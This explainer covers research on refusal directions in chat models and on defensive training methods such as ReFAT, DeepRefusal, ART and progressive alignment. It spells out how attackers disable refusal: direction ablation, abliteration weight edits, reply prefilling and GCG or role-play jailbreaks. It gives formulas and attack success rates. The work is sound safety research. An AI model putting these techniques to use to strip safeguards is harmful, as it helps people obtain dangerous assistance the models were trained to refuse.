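# Iterative ablation and retraining to build independent refusal mechanisms in language models

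## How chat models refuse, and why one failure can disable refusal

Iterative ablation and retraining is a proposed safety training method for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train chat models to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as instructions for breaking into a house. In many models, refusal depends heavily on one internal feature, and suppressing that feature tends to disable refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) proposes finding the feature, removing it during training, and retraining the model to refuse without it. The cycle then repeats with every feature found so far removed. The method aims to give the model several independent ways of refusing, any one of which is enough.

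Independent refusal mechanisms are meant to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play or a persuasive argument, some scramble its words, and some add a string of near-gibberish found by a search program. The case for building independent mechanisms rests on evidence that these different prompts have much the same effect inside the model.

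### Activations and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, called a vector, that changes as it passes through the model's layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this changing vector, the residual stream, as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The vector at any layer is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

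The individual entries in an activation vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space. Their working hypothesis is that a concept such as truthfulness or positive sentiment corresponds to a direction, and that the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present.

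The usual way to estimate a direction for refusal is the difference-in-means. Take a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of benign ones, record the activation $h(x)$ for each prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Averaging washes out whatever varies from prompt to prompt within a set and leaves what separates the two sets. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a vector $\hat{r}$ of length 1. To test whether the direction has anything to do with refusal, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. They either add it to an activation or ablate it, which means subtracting the activation's component along it:

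$$\text{addition: } h' = h + r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - (\hat{r}\cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and harmful prompts average (5, 5) while benign ones average (2, 1). The difference is $r$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful prompt with activation (7, 1) has a component along this direction of 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Ablation subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and leaves (4, −3), whose component along the direction is zero. The part of the activation at right angles to the direction is unchanged. Adding $r$ to a benign activation of (1, 2) gives (4, 6) and raises its component from 2.2 to 7.2, close to the harmful average of 7.

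In this example, the average benign prompt has a component of 2, so setting the component to zero takes it below what is typical even of benign text. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) saw performance drop significantly in small early experiments when they zeroed the component, and for their measurements they reset it to the benign average instead. Coalson and Hong set it to zero.

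### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets). For each model they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer and at every token position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. From these candidates they kept the one that best disabled refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, while least disturbing the model's other behaviour.

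Arditi and colleagues then ablated that direction at every layer and token. On 100 harmful instructions that the models had almost always refused, they now refused less often and produced unsafe answers. Adding the vector for that direction only at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

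*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formulas to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with refused and non-refused prompts as the two sets.

### How researchers score refusal

How strong such a result looks depends on the measure used. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge, usually another language model, rates as answered harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. Coalson and Hong use the judge that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The rate tracks harmful content, not the absence of a refusal. A rambling answer, for example, isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm.

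The compliance rate is the share of benign requests that a model answers, and over-refusal is wrongly refusing such requests. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so the two rates should be read together. Coalson and Hong measure compliance on 1,000 everyday instructions and on 50 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. They detect refusals by searching for stock phrases. Each XSTest prompt changes the compliance rate on that set by two percentage points. Before any extra safety training, Llama2-7B answered 72% of the XSTest prompts, while the other four models in their main comparison answered 94% to 100%.

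Attack success rates in the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues varied more across models than its title suggests. On 159 HarmBench requests, removing the direction produced success rates of 78% to 84% on three Qwen models. On three Llama-2 models, the rates were only 4% to 23% with the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but 61% to 80% without it. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, though further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggested that its wording alone did not explain the gap.

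### Why refusal fails open

Coalson and Hong repeated the ablation on four models, using 200 harmful requests and no jailbreak. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Unmodified | Direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.5 | 92.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.5 | 60.0 |

Ablation requires access to the model's internals, which somebody typing into a chat window doesn't have. So Coalson and Hong also tested jailbreak prompts, measuring the cosine similarity between the same direction and the model's activations, averaged over the layers. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two vectors point the same way. All six kinds of jailbreak they tried lowered the average similarity substantially compared with the plain harmful requests, by up to 83%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports the same marked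 decline under adversarial prompts.

Yu and colleagues tested whether this drop helps cause jailbreaks or is only a side effect, using three models and four kinds of attack. The average change in activation that each attack produced pointed against the refusal direction far more than chance would explain. When they reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the component along that direction at its usual value for undisguised harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. Coalson and Hong ran a similar check on a version of Gemma2-9B that remained vulnerable after additional refusal training. A jailbreak that reverses the order of words succeeded 82% of the time and cut activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity reduced the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length as a control left it at 80%.

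These restoration tests are good evidence, though not quite conclusive. Pushing a model along this direction makes it refuse questions about yoga, so restoring the direction might produce a refusal even if the jailbreak had also disrupted something else. Results on Gemma2-9B give some reason to suspect this. Ablating the direction in the original model yields a 60% success rate, but two of the six jailbreaks reach 81% and 82%, so those two must do more than suppress that one estimated direction.

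Coalson and Hong describe the weakness in terms from safety engineering. A safeguard fails open if losing one part removes the protection, as when a magnetic door lock releases in a power cut, and fails closed if the door stays locked. By this standard, the models in the table fail open, even though other refusal features exist. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

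A model can have several refusal features and still stop refusing when one is removed. Suppose it refuses whenever its refusal features add up to more than 6, and on some harmful request three features contribute 5, 1 and 1. Removing the first leaves a total of 2, so the model complies. If each had contributed 7, the model would still refuse after losing any two. The smaller features may also get their input from the main one, so that removing it turns them off too. Testing for a backup therefore requires removing the main feature and checking whether the model still refuses, rather than just counting features. In these four models, refusal mostly did not survive the removal.

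*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the refusal direction from a harmfulness direction, which is estimated at the last token of the user's instruction and tracks whether the model recognizes the request as harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, a role-play jailbreak suppressed refusal but left harmfulness intact, while disguising the request as code suppressed both. When a second language model reworded the request to look innocent, harmfulness fell but the refusal direction stayed active. Coalson and Hong, however, found reduced refusal activity under the same rewording attack. The results may differ because the two groups used different models, or because Chua and colleagues found their pattern across the layers where the two directions are clearly separate, whereas Coalson and Hong averaged over all layers. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reviews earlier studies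 in which some jailbreaks lowered harmfulness and others lowered refusal while harmfulness stayed encoded.

If a defence adds refusal mechanisms that all depend on the model first recognising harm, a prompt that blocks this recognition could disable all of them at once.

### Who is attacking

How much this matters in practice depends on what an attacker can access. The weakest attacker can only write prompts. They may adapt the wording over several turns, as Chua and colleagues specify, but cannot change the weights, the system prompt or the training data. Finding some of these jailbreaks requires a search with access to the model's internals, but the resulting attack is still only text, which can reduce activation along the refusal direction only indirectly. Coalson and Hong designed their method to defend against this attacker.

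An attacker who controls the start of the reply can bypass refusal more directly, by prefilling the reply with agreeable words. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so it is likely to continue agreeably. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that prefilling works because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of the reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the paper's harmful test requests. When Qi and colleagues made the raw Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that opening alone cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, as they prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rates for safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%. Ordinary training gives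 a model little practice at recovering from such a start, because human writers do not naturally write examples that begin to comply and then refuse.

Whether a user can prefill a model's response depends on how they access the model. Anthropic offered prefilling for its Claude models in 2024, but Claude 4.6 and later versions do not support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software maker Agno. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can prefill its responses, and *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that recent downloadable models are still vulnerable to prefill attacks.

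The strongest attackers have the model's weights. They can ablate the refusal direction exactly, whereas a prompt only weakens it, and they can make the change permanent. Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights so that no layer writes along the direction is mathematically equivalent to ablating it at every step. The edit requires neither further training nor examples of harmful answers. Attackers with the weights can also train the model further. In an experiment by Qi and colleagues, six small updates on harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

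## Training a model to refuse with one refusal direction removed

Jailbreak prompts vary widely in wording, but many work largely by suppressing the refusal direction. A developer can therefore put a model into much the same internal state by ablating that direction, without writing any jailbreaks, and then train the model to refuse anyway. Two published methods, ReFAT and DeepRefusal, do this. A third, abliteration-resistant tuning, also removes the direction during training but penalises harmful replies instead of teaching the model to refuse. All three are forms of adversarial training, which means training a model on cases altered to make it fail.

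The obvious way to do adversarial training with a chat model is to collect jailbreak prompts and train on them. Finding the prompts is slow because text is made of discrete tokens. A search program can't change a word slightly and check whether the model moves closer to complying, so it has to try many substitutions. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, estimated that R2D2, a method that searches for such prompts throughout training, took 6,558 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training. Training on collected prompts also covers only the kinds of attack that the developer thought to run.

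### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations and leaves the text alone. Activations vary continuously, so gradient descent can find a damaging disturbance in a few steps. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns a request into activations at some layer, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns those activations into a reply. With $x_i$ for a request and $y_i$ for the reply the developer wants, training solves

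$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives the wanted reply a low probability. The inner step searches for the disturbance $\delta_i$ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss despite that disturbance. Without the limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the disturbance, the inner step could scramble the activations so thoroughly that no weights would recover the wanted reply.

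Casper and colleagues argued that activations represent concepts more compactly than text does, so a small change to the activations may produce a failure that only a rare prompt would otherwise trigger. They did not have in mind an attacker who can access the activations. Some of the altered activations correspond to no real prompt, which they counted as an advantage because training on a wider range of states may cover attacks that nobody has found yet. Across image classification, text classification and text generation, the method usually gave a better trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness to new attacks than input-level training did. In some configurations, however, it made a language model more responsive to a trojan, a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted earlier.

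In that version the disturbance pushes the model away from the wanted reply in any direction that works. Sheshadri and colleagues instead aimed it at a particular harmful reply $\tilde{y}_i$, so that the inner step became

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The training disturbed the residual stream at four evenly spaced layers, only at the tokens of the request, and combined this with refusal training and a similar disturbance of the vectors that enter the first layer. On Llama3-8B, the combination cut the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8%, while refusal training alone cut it to 13.5%. The success rate of GCG, a program that searches for a near-gibberish string to append to the request, fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. The procedure took nine times as much computation as refusal training, and the model's score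 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Such training does not guarantee that refusal will survive ablation. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied the untargeted method to Llama2-7B. Refusal became more concentrated in the activation space, although they had expected the disturbances to spread it out. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with 54% in the original model. When each model's own refusal direction was ablated, the trained model refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the training clearly did not protect refusal against ablation.

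The targeted method did no better in the DeepRefusal tests in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. No prefilling attacks succeeded on a version of Llama3-8B trained this way, but ablation succeeded 91.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the unmodified model. This may be because the inner search isn't aimed specifically at the refusal direction. The search also leaves the reply tokens unchanged, whereas ablation can act on every token the model reads or writes.

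### ReFAT: replacing the search with a calculation

If the most damaging disturbance is roughly the removal of the refusal direction, a developer can compute that direction instead of running the inner search. Yu and colleagues tested this premise on three models. They disturbed the residual stream with a refusal vector of length 1 and, separately, with each of 99 random vectors of the same length, then ranked all 100 by how far they shifted the model from refusing toward complying. Refusal vectors from the last few layers ranked near the top.

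This is a fairly weak test of "worst case". In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the few directions that matter for any given behaviour, so outranking 99 of them is not hard. A comparison with a disturbance found by gradient descent would have been a harder test. The shortcut's performance in training is a better argument for using it.

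Yu and colleagues named their method refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT. It runs as follows:

1. Every four training steps, draw 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the training data and compute a difference-in-means direction at each layer, using the last token of the request.
2. On a harmful request, ablate these directions with probability 0.5, each at its own layer, across the last three-quarters of the layers.
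3. Train the model to produce a refusal, whether or not the ablation took place.
4. Train the model to answer harmless requests, always without ablation.

The directions need recomputing because each update to the weights also shifts the activations. Written as a loss to minimise, the procedure is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = {} & -p\;\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x,\, H(x) - R)\big] \\
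& -(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x,\, H(x))\big] \\
& -\mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x,\, H(x))\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $f_\theta(y \mid x, \cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to request $x$. $D_r$ contains harmful requests paired with refusals, and $D_u$ contains harmless requests paired with helpful answers. $H(x)$ is the activations, $H(x) - R$ is those activations after ablation, and $p$ is a probability, set to 0.5. The first line trains the model to refuse with the direction removed, the second trains it to refuse under normal conditions, and the third preserves its helpfulness.

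Training takes much less computation without the search. That computation consists mainly of forward passes, which run the model, and backward passes, which work out how to change its weights. Yu and colleagues count an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass for ReFAT, compared with 11 of each for latent adversarial training. They trained on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 from XSTest, going through the data once. Going through it more often tended to overfit the models and raise the average attack success rate.

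They then ablated the refusal direction in the finished models. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Unmodified | Refusal training only | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The models in the middle column were trained on the same refusals without ablation, so training with ablation accounts for the further drop. After ReFAT, ablation did little to increase harmful answers from Llama3-8B, which already answered 7.6% of the harmful requests harmfully with no attack.

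ReFAT's advantage over other defences was less consistent against jailbreak prompts. With PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers, the attack success rate on Llama3-8B fell from 29.9% to 11.5%, the lowest of any defence Yu and colleagues tested. With GCG, the rate was 13.3% for ReFAT and 9.1% for latent adversarial training. Helpfulness declined only slightly, with MMLU scores dropping by at most 0.7 points. Compliance on XSTest fell by four points on Mistral-7B and hardly changed on the other two models.

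A ReFAT-trained model might do worse against a stronger ablation attack than the one Yu and colleagues used. Their attack got the unmodified Llama3-8B to answer harmfully only 53.3% of the time, whereas Coalson and Hong's reached 92.0% on the same model. Yu and colleagues ablated a separate direction at each layer and reset its component to the benign average, while Coalson and Hong zeroed one carefully selected direction everywhere. The two tests also used different requests and judges. Trying the stronger attack on ReFAT is difficult because ReFAT has no official implementation. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison after failing to reproduce its results reliably. Other groups have since trained their own versions, and *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) did so across six model families.

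With the direction ablated, the unmodified Llama3-8B called a request for help with identity theft "a sneaky question" and then listed the steps. Under the same ablation, the ReFAT-trained model also opened in a jokey tone but declined a sentence later. The replies suggest that ablation still affected the trained model's opening, but that the model could refuse through some other mechanism.

Some GCG strings still defeated the trained model by making it switch to Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suspected this happened because they had computed the refusal directions from conventional English instructions, and they suggested using more varied text.

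### DeepRefusal: random removal and harmful openings

DeepRefusal, which Xie and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, fixes the direction before training starts. They chose it using much the same procedure as Arditi and colleagues. They had also tried recomputing the direction during training, but found the recomputed directions too unstable to reliably cause refusal when added and prevent it when ablated.

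What varies in DeepRefusal is where the ablation happens. For layer $l$ and token $t$,

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, (\hat{r} \cdot h_{l,t})\, \hat{r}, \qquad Q_l,\, M_{l,t} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

$Q_l$, which applies to a whole layer, and $M_{l,t}$, which applies to a single token within that layer, are random switches that equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Ablation occurs only where both equal 1, so with $p = 0.5$ it affects a quarter of the layer-and-token positions on average. Separate switches control ablation of each layer's attention output, its feed-forward output, and the residual stream.

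The model therefore trains with many partial removals of the refusal direction. The direction may be removed at one layer and return at the next if that layer writes it again. Xie and colleagues wanted the model to be able to rebuild its refusal at any depth and at any point in the reply.

Their training data also contains harmful openings, an idea they took from Qi and colleagues. In these examples, 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply come first and the refusal follows, so the model gets practice at changing course. With $x'$ for a harmful request, $y'_{\le k}$ for the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probabilities, the loss is

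$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x', y'_{\le k};\, h')\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x;\, h')\big]$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. In the first term $y$ is a refusal. The second term covers the plain examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. As the loss is written, the random ablation applies to all of them, so the model also practises being helpful with the direction partly missing. ReFAT ablates only on harmful requests.

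Training used 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 harmless ones that look harmful, and took about 45 minutes on a single GPU. After training, the attack success rate under ablation fell from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama3-8B and from 78.9% to zero on Gemma-7B. It fell less on Llama2-7B, from 90.4% to 36.9%.

The Llama2-7B result is the most informative of the three because Xie and colleagues attacked the model in two ways. When they ablated the direction computed before training, no attacks succeeded. The 36.9% attack success rate came from ablating a new direction, estimated from the trained model. Training had taught the model to refuse without the old direction, but much of its refusal had come to depend on another one.

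The same pattern shows up on Llama3-8B when ablation during training is less frequent. Xie and colleagues varied $p$ and measured over-refusal on 200 harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages:

| Probability $p$ | Attack success, original direction ablated | Attack success, new direction ablated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
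| 0.1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At $p = 0.3$, the model mostly still refused with its original direction removed, but removing a newly estimated direction disabled refusal in nearly three-quarters of cases. Protection against removal of the new direction increased sharply between $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.5$. (The main results list 0.2% at $p = 0.5$, not the 3.3% shown here.) The sweep covers only Llama3-8B, so it is unclear whether more frequent ablation would have made the method work on Llama2-7B.

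Over-refusal also rises steadily, and at $p = 1$ the model refused almost half of the harmless requests. This is probably because a model that must often refuse without its best indicator of harm relies on cruder cues, such as alarming words. But plain refusal training on the same data, with neither ablation nor harmful openings, also produced a high over-refusal rate of 39.5%.

At $p = 0.5$, Llama3-8B's robustness did not depend on one particular estimate of the refusal direction. Xie and colleagues estimated the direction in three other ways, and none raised attack success above 1.3%. Two of these methods came from work that treats refusal as a cone of many directions. The third draws a boundary between harmful and harmless activations and takes the direction perpendicular to it.

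Removing the harmful openings from the recipe separates their contribution from that of ablation:

| Training of Llama3-8B | Ablation | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful openings only | 77.7 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| Random ablation only | 0.0 | 83.7 | 50.0 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Each ingredient protects against the attack it imitates but does almost nothing against the other. A model can learn to refuse with its refusal direction removed and still comply when someone else writes the first words of its response. Defending against GCG required both ingredients, which fits Yu and colleagues' observation that GCG, like ablation, tends to succeed by getting the model to begin in a compliant tone. Each GCG figure is based on 100 requests, but a drop from 50% to 2% is far too large to be noise.

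DeepRefusal also lowered Llama3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, though the model kept its MMLU score. On Mistral-7B, disguising harmful requests as programming tasks still worked 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5% before training.

### ART: simulating the weight edit

ReFAT and DeepRefusal ablate activations while the model runs. An attacker who has downloaded a model is more likely to remove the refusal direction permanently by editing the weights, which is known as abliteration. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) built that edit into a training method called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART).

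Their version of the attack changes one layer at a time. It computes a difference-in-means direction $\hat{r}$ for the layer and replaces each output matrix $W$ of its attention and feed-forward parts with

$$W' = W\,(I - s\,\hat{r}\hat{r}^\top)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave $W$ unchanged. With $s = 1$ the edit cancels the component along $\hat{r}$, and with $s = 2$ it reverses it. The attack tries three values of $s$ at every layer and counts a request as broken if any of the edited models answers it harmfully. Llama3.1-8B gives the attacker 96 tries per request, so the success rates below run well above what a single edit would achieve. They are not comparable with the figures for ReFAT and DeepRefusal.

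During training, ART edits each layer in turn and keeps the edit that makes a batch of harmful replies most likely. To save time, it repeats this choice only every ten steps. It then works out how to make those replies less likely in the edited model and applies that change to the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\gamma_{\text{ar}} \nabla_{\tilde{\theta}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}} + \gamma_{\text{ret}} \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}\big)$$

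$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}} = -\log\big(\text{CE}(f_{\tilde{\theta}}(y^-),\, y^-) + \varepsilon\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \text{CE}(f_\theta(y^+),\, y^+)$$

The edited weights are $\tilde{\theta}$, the harmful replies $y^-$ and the safe replies $y^+$. CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and $\eta$ is the step size. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}}$ makes harmful text less likely after the edit, and lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$ makes safe replies more likely before the edit. Kuo and colleagues gave the safe replies twice the weight of the harmful ones. Applying the edited model's gradient to the original weights is a shortcut, because it ignores how changing the weights changes the edit the attacker would make.

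ART trains the edited model only by penalising harmful text, not by training it to refuse. Kuo and colleagues left refusals out of this part of the loss because including them made the model refuse more benign requests. An edited model could therefore satisfy the objective by answering harmful requests with nonsense. That would still frustrate an attacker, but it wouldn't be a second way of refusing.

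On Gemma3-1B, ART reduced the weight edit's success rate from 93% to 49%. When the attacker also prefilled the opening of the response, the success rate fell from 96% to 67%. Refusals of ordinary benign requests rose from zero to 11%. On Llama3.1-8B, the weight edit's success rate fell from 99% to 65%.

ART did not protect the model against further fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and the attack success rate was 76.6% without ART and 76.8% with it. This is unsurprising, because ART simulates only one kind of edit during training and leaves the model's harmful knowledge largely in place. Combining ART with TAR, a defence that simulates harmful fine-tuning during training, worked better than TAR alone. The attack success rate fell from 50.4% to 43.0% for fine-tuning and from 83.0% to 67.0% for the weight edit.

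These are early results from deliberately light training of 200 steps on Gemma3-1B and 1,000 on Llama3.1-8B. Narrow testing is also common in this area. *INSEP* (2026) reports that no earlier defence against abliteration had been tested against more than one type of abliteration attack.

### Why one removal at a time may leave only one fallback

Coalson and Hong object that ReFAT and DeepRefusal suppress only one direction at a time, so the model can still use other refusal mechanisms it already has. Suppose a model has two refusal features, A and B, and either is enough to produce a refusal. Whichever one ReFAT removes, the other still produces the refusal. The loss stays low, so training does not push the model to develop a third feature, and an attack that suppresses A and B together still succeeds.

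DeepRefusal requires even less, because the direction it removes never changes. A model could move all of its refusal from A to B and still do well in training, but B would then be a single point of failure, as A was. Llama2-7B seems to have partly done this. ART trains against only one single-layer edit at a time, and its objective doesn't require a fallback refusal.

Training can produce more than its objective requires. The DeepRefusal version of Llama3-8B resisted removal of every estimate of the refusal direction that Xie and colleagues tried. Evidence from removing several directions together is harder to interpret. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026), a ReFAT-trained model refused 60.0% of harmful requests after a rank-1 removal, 40.8% at rank 8 and 75.8% at rank 16. But training requires a third or fourth mechanism only if the model has to refuse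 with all the earlier ones removed at once.

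## Finding a new refusal direction in each round

To make a model refuse with several directions removed, a developer has to know which directions to remove, and training keeps changing them. Coalson and Hong therefore search again in every round of their method, which they call progressive alignment. A round is one pass through the training data, and they run ten. The search leaves the model's weights alone and works as follows:

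1. Compute a difference-in-means direction from the current model's activations.
2. Use that direction as the starting point for refusal direction optimization (RDO), which adjusts it by gradient descent.
3. Discard any candidate that lies within the span of the directions found earlier. The span is every vector that scaling and adding those directions can produce.
4. Keep the remaining candidate with the lowest loss.

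### Refusal direction optimization

Difference-in-means compares two sets of activations without checking what happens when the resulting direction is added or removed. Arditi and colleagues dealt with this by testing many candidates afterwards. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, built the test into the search. They wanted a direction with two properties. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its replies to harmless ones unchanged. RDO turns these into a loss with three terms:

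$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$$

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} &= \text{CE}\big(f_{\text{ablate}(r)}(p_{\text{harm}}),\; t_{\text{answer}}\big) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} &= \text{CE}\big(f_{\text{add}(\alpha\hat{r},\,l)}(p_{\text{safe}}),\; t_{\text{refusal}}\big) \\
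\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} &= \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{t} f_{i,t}\,\log\frac{f_{i,t}}{f^{\,\text{ablate}(r)}_{i,t}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The ablation term is computed with $r$ removed at every layer and token while the model processes a harmful prompt, $p_{\text{harm}}$. The term is low when the model assigns a high probability to a harmful answer, $t_{\text{answer}}$.

The addition term is low when adding the direction at a single layer $l$ makes the model likely to respond to a harmless prompt $p_{\text{safe}}$ with the refusal $t_{\text{refusal}}$. Wollschläger and colleagues set $\alpha$, the amount added, to the length of the difference-in-means vector.

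The retain term measures how much ablating $r$ changes the model's predictions on a harmless prompt. At each position $i$ in the model's ordinary reply, it compares the probability $f_{i,t}$ of every possible next token $t$ with and without the ablation. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the intact model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and ablation shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09.

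Wollschläger and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for ablation, 0.2 for addition and 1.0 for retention. They started from a random vector, trained on 1,184 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and rescaled the vector to length 1 after every step. Once the loss stopped improving, they took the directions from the last 20 steps and chose among them using Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure. Coalson and Hong's version differs by starting from the difference-in-means direction.

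On Llama3-8B, splitting the weight between the first two terms anywhere from 20:80 to 80:20 gave a direction whose removal produced attack success rates above 80%. With the addition term alone, the rate was only 20%. The direction found that way could trigger refusal, but the model could mostly refuse without it. This matters for progressive alignment because its later rounds search for directions in models that are supposed to keep refusing when any one direction is removed.

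On Qwen2.5-3B, raising the retain term's weight to as much as 4 reduced the side effects of ablation with little loss of attack success. Above 4, attack success dropped sharply.

### What RDO adds to difference-in-means

Ablating a direction found with RDO doesn't work much better than ablating one found with difference-in-means. In Wollschläger and colleagues' tests, ablation with RDO succeeded 80.3% of the time on Llama3-8B and 76.8% on Gemma2-9B, compared with 79.7% and 79.1% for difference-in-means. When Coalson and Hong ran both on the unmodified Gemma2-9B, RDO succeeded 44.0% of the time and difference-in-means 60.0%.

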